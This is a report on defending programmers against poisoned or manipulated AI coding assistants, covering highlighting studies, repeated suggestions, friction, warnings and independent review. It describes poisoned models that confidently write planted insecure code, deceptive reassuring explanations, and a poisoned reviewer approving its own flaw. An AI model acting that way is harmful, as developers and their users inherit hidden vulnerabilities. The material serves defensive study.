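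An attacker who controls the suggestion can usually write the explanation too. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The trial did not involve code, but the malicious command in the shared chatbot conversation also came with assurances that it was safe. An explanation is useful as a defence only if it comes from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate scanner or a software library's documentation.

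### Highlights

A code editor can also mark the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways to choose those parts. One highlighted tokens that the model had given a low probability. The other highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these, the researchers had six programmers correct each piece of code beforehand and marked what at least four of them had edited.

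Thirty other programmers then corrected faulty code from Codex in three tasks of up to ten minutes each. Everyone used both kinds of highlighting and a version without highlights.

| Result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | Not applicable | 73.9% | 35.3% |
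| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlighting likely edits made people significantly faster than highlighting low-probability tokens, but the improvement over no highlights was marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The highlights directed people's attention, since people changed nearly two-thirds of the tokens that other programmers had edited.

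Neither method would likely mark a planted flaw. A successfully poisoned model gives the insecure code a high probability because the attacker trained it to write that code. Highlights based on editing reflect what programmers notice, and programmers seldom change a joined query that works. In one task, for example, the highlighting marked a single unnecessary "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test supplied, but the program still failed on a case the tests didn't cover.

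Highlighting might also make people check the rest of the code less carefully. The programmers left 87.1% of unhighlighted tokens unchanged when likely edits were highlighted, and 79.3% of all tokens unchanged when there was no highlighting. This difference isn't enough to show whether they checked less carefully, because the highlights had already separated out most of the tokens that needed editing. But people who took the lack of a highlight to mean that code was safe would be more likely to miss a manipulated line in it.

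### Several suggestions at once

When an assistant gives only one answer, people may not realise that it could have given a different one. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model and understood more when they saw several of its answers, some of which were inconsistent. The inconsistencies were ordinary ones, not caused by an attacker.

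Comparing repeated answers may not expose a manipulated assistant, because they could all contain the same flaw. In the plug-in attack by Jenko and colleagues, 73% of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's completions were vulnerable. If each task had that rate, three separate completions would all be vulnerable about 39% of the time, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The figure is higher if the rate varies between tasks, because some tasks would then produce the flaw almost every time.

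Completions from different companies' models would make a better comparison, since poisoning one model doesn't affect the others. The completions could still match if the models' prompts all contain the same planted comment, and five models have been found to invent the same package names. Even when the completions differ, the developer has to know which one is secure. Someone who sees a query built by joining strings next to one that uses a placeholder might choose the joined one because it looks simpler.

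### Where to add friction

Pausing before every suggestion would take a lot of time. Suppose a developer sees 200 suggestions a day, two of them relevant to security, and each pause lasts ten seconds (all invented figures). Pausing every time would take about 33 minutes a day, while pausing only for the security-relevant suggestions would take 20 seconds. With so few pauses, the developer would have time for a more demanding check at each one, such as comparing the code with a guideline.

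An editor can recognise many of these places without knowing whether the suggestion is insecure. It could look for code that queries a database, encrypts data, stores a password or runs a system command. An attacker can disguise a flaw in a database query, but the code still has to query the database. However, the attacker can choose a place the editor doesn't look for. For example, code that looks routine can lack a check on who may edit a profile.

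Accepting a suggestion should also take more effort than rejecting it, because Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting one takes extra work.

Developers might also start to dismiss frequent warnings without reading them, which would be sensible if most were false alarms. In the invented example of 100,000 suggestions, about 64% of warnings would be false alarms if an editor displayed one for everything the filter flagged. Bappy and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers misinterpreted static analysis warnings or lacked the context to judge how serious they were. Fewer warnings, each with a specific correction, would probably work better, although the MD5 experiment was too short to measure whether people become used to them.

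A code editor could go further and withhold AI suggestions at security-critical points. This sets *m*, the chance of seeing a manipulated suggestion, to zero there, so the attack adds no harm. But developers would then rely on their own habits, which may be no safer than an ordinary assistant's suggestions. A better compromise might be to show a fixed example that a security specialist has reviewed, because an attacker who poisons the model can't change it.

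Hiding suggestions that users would probably reject is a different measure that mainly saves time. Jiang and colleagues predicted whether users would accept suggestions without considering what the code did. A display rule based on similar predictions would hide the manipulated suggestions that users would reject anyway and still show the ones they would accept.

Deliberately delaying or withholding suggestions can also mislead, because a developer may take their absence to mean that the code needs no more changes. The editor could avoid this by displaying a message that it has turned off suggestions for this section and that the code still needs checking.

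None of these measures helps if the attacker controls the editor extension that implements them. A malicious extension can remove the warning, skip the delay and highlight the wrong line. The company would have to enforce its checks somewhere else, such as on the server that receives the finished code.

### Checks that don't depend on the same person

Tests, scans and review can catch a flaw after a developer has accepted it, which lowers *s*, its survival. They can also catch mistakes that more attention would not prevent. A developer who believes MD5 is secure may ignore a warning about it, but can't submit the code if an automatic rule rejects MD5 for password storage. The rule must be narrow, because programs also use MD5 for harmless purposes, such as checking whether a file has changed.

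There is evidence that automated measures help with ordinary vulnerabilities. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* analysed the histories of more than 50,000 code repositories. Security alerts, security updates and code scanning all had significant positive effects, although their sizes differed greatly. The study did not test planted flaws, which an attacker could design to pass the scans.

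AI code review has improved quickly. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that overall rates of detecting and repairing known vulnerabilities rose from about 50% with GPT-4o in October 2024 to about 75–80% with newer models in September 2025. Static scanners had already found all of these vulnerabilities, so the test doesn't show how well the models would detect flaws that scanners miss.

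The reviewing model should be independent of the one that wrote the code. A poisoned model may approve its own planted flaw, and a different model may be misled if it reads the same planted comments. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted and agentic programming and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Running the code on a test input avoids this reliance, as long as someone other than the manipulated assistant decides what to test. For example, if a test searches the student database for "Women's Studies", the apostrophe breaks a query built by joining strings, however confident the suggestion looked.

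Human review also works best when the reviewer judges the code independently. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, adding a second person who used the same automated aid didn't help, so a colleague who sees the assistant's reassuring explanation may add little. Reviewers are often short of time, so it would make sense for them to focus on the security-critical code that triggers a pause.

Combining the two kinds of defence can be effective. If a guideline halves the number of planted flaws that developers accept, and an independent check halves the share of accepted flaws that survive, a quarter as many remain as with neither defence. This assumes that developers don't accept more suggestions because they expect the check to catch problems.

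No colleague reviews a pasted command, so a pause before it runs may be the user's last chance to stop an attack. The pause needs to come with an explanation of what the command will do, since the user may have pasted it because they didn't know how to do the task themselves.
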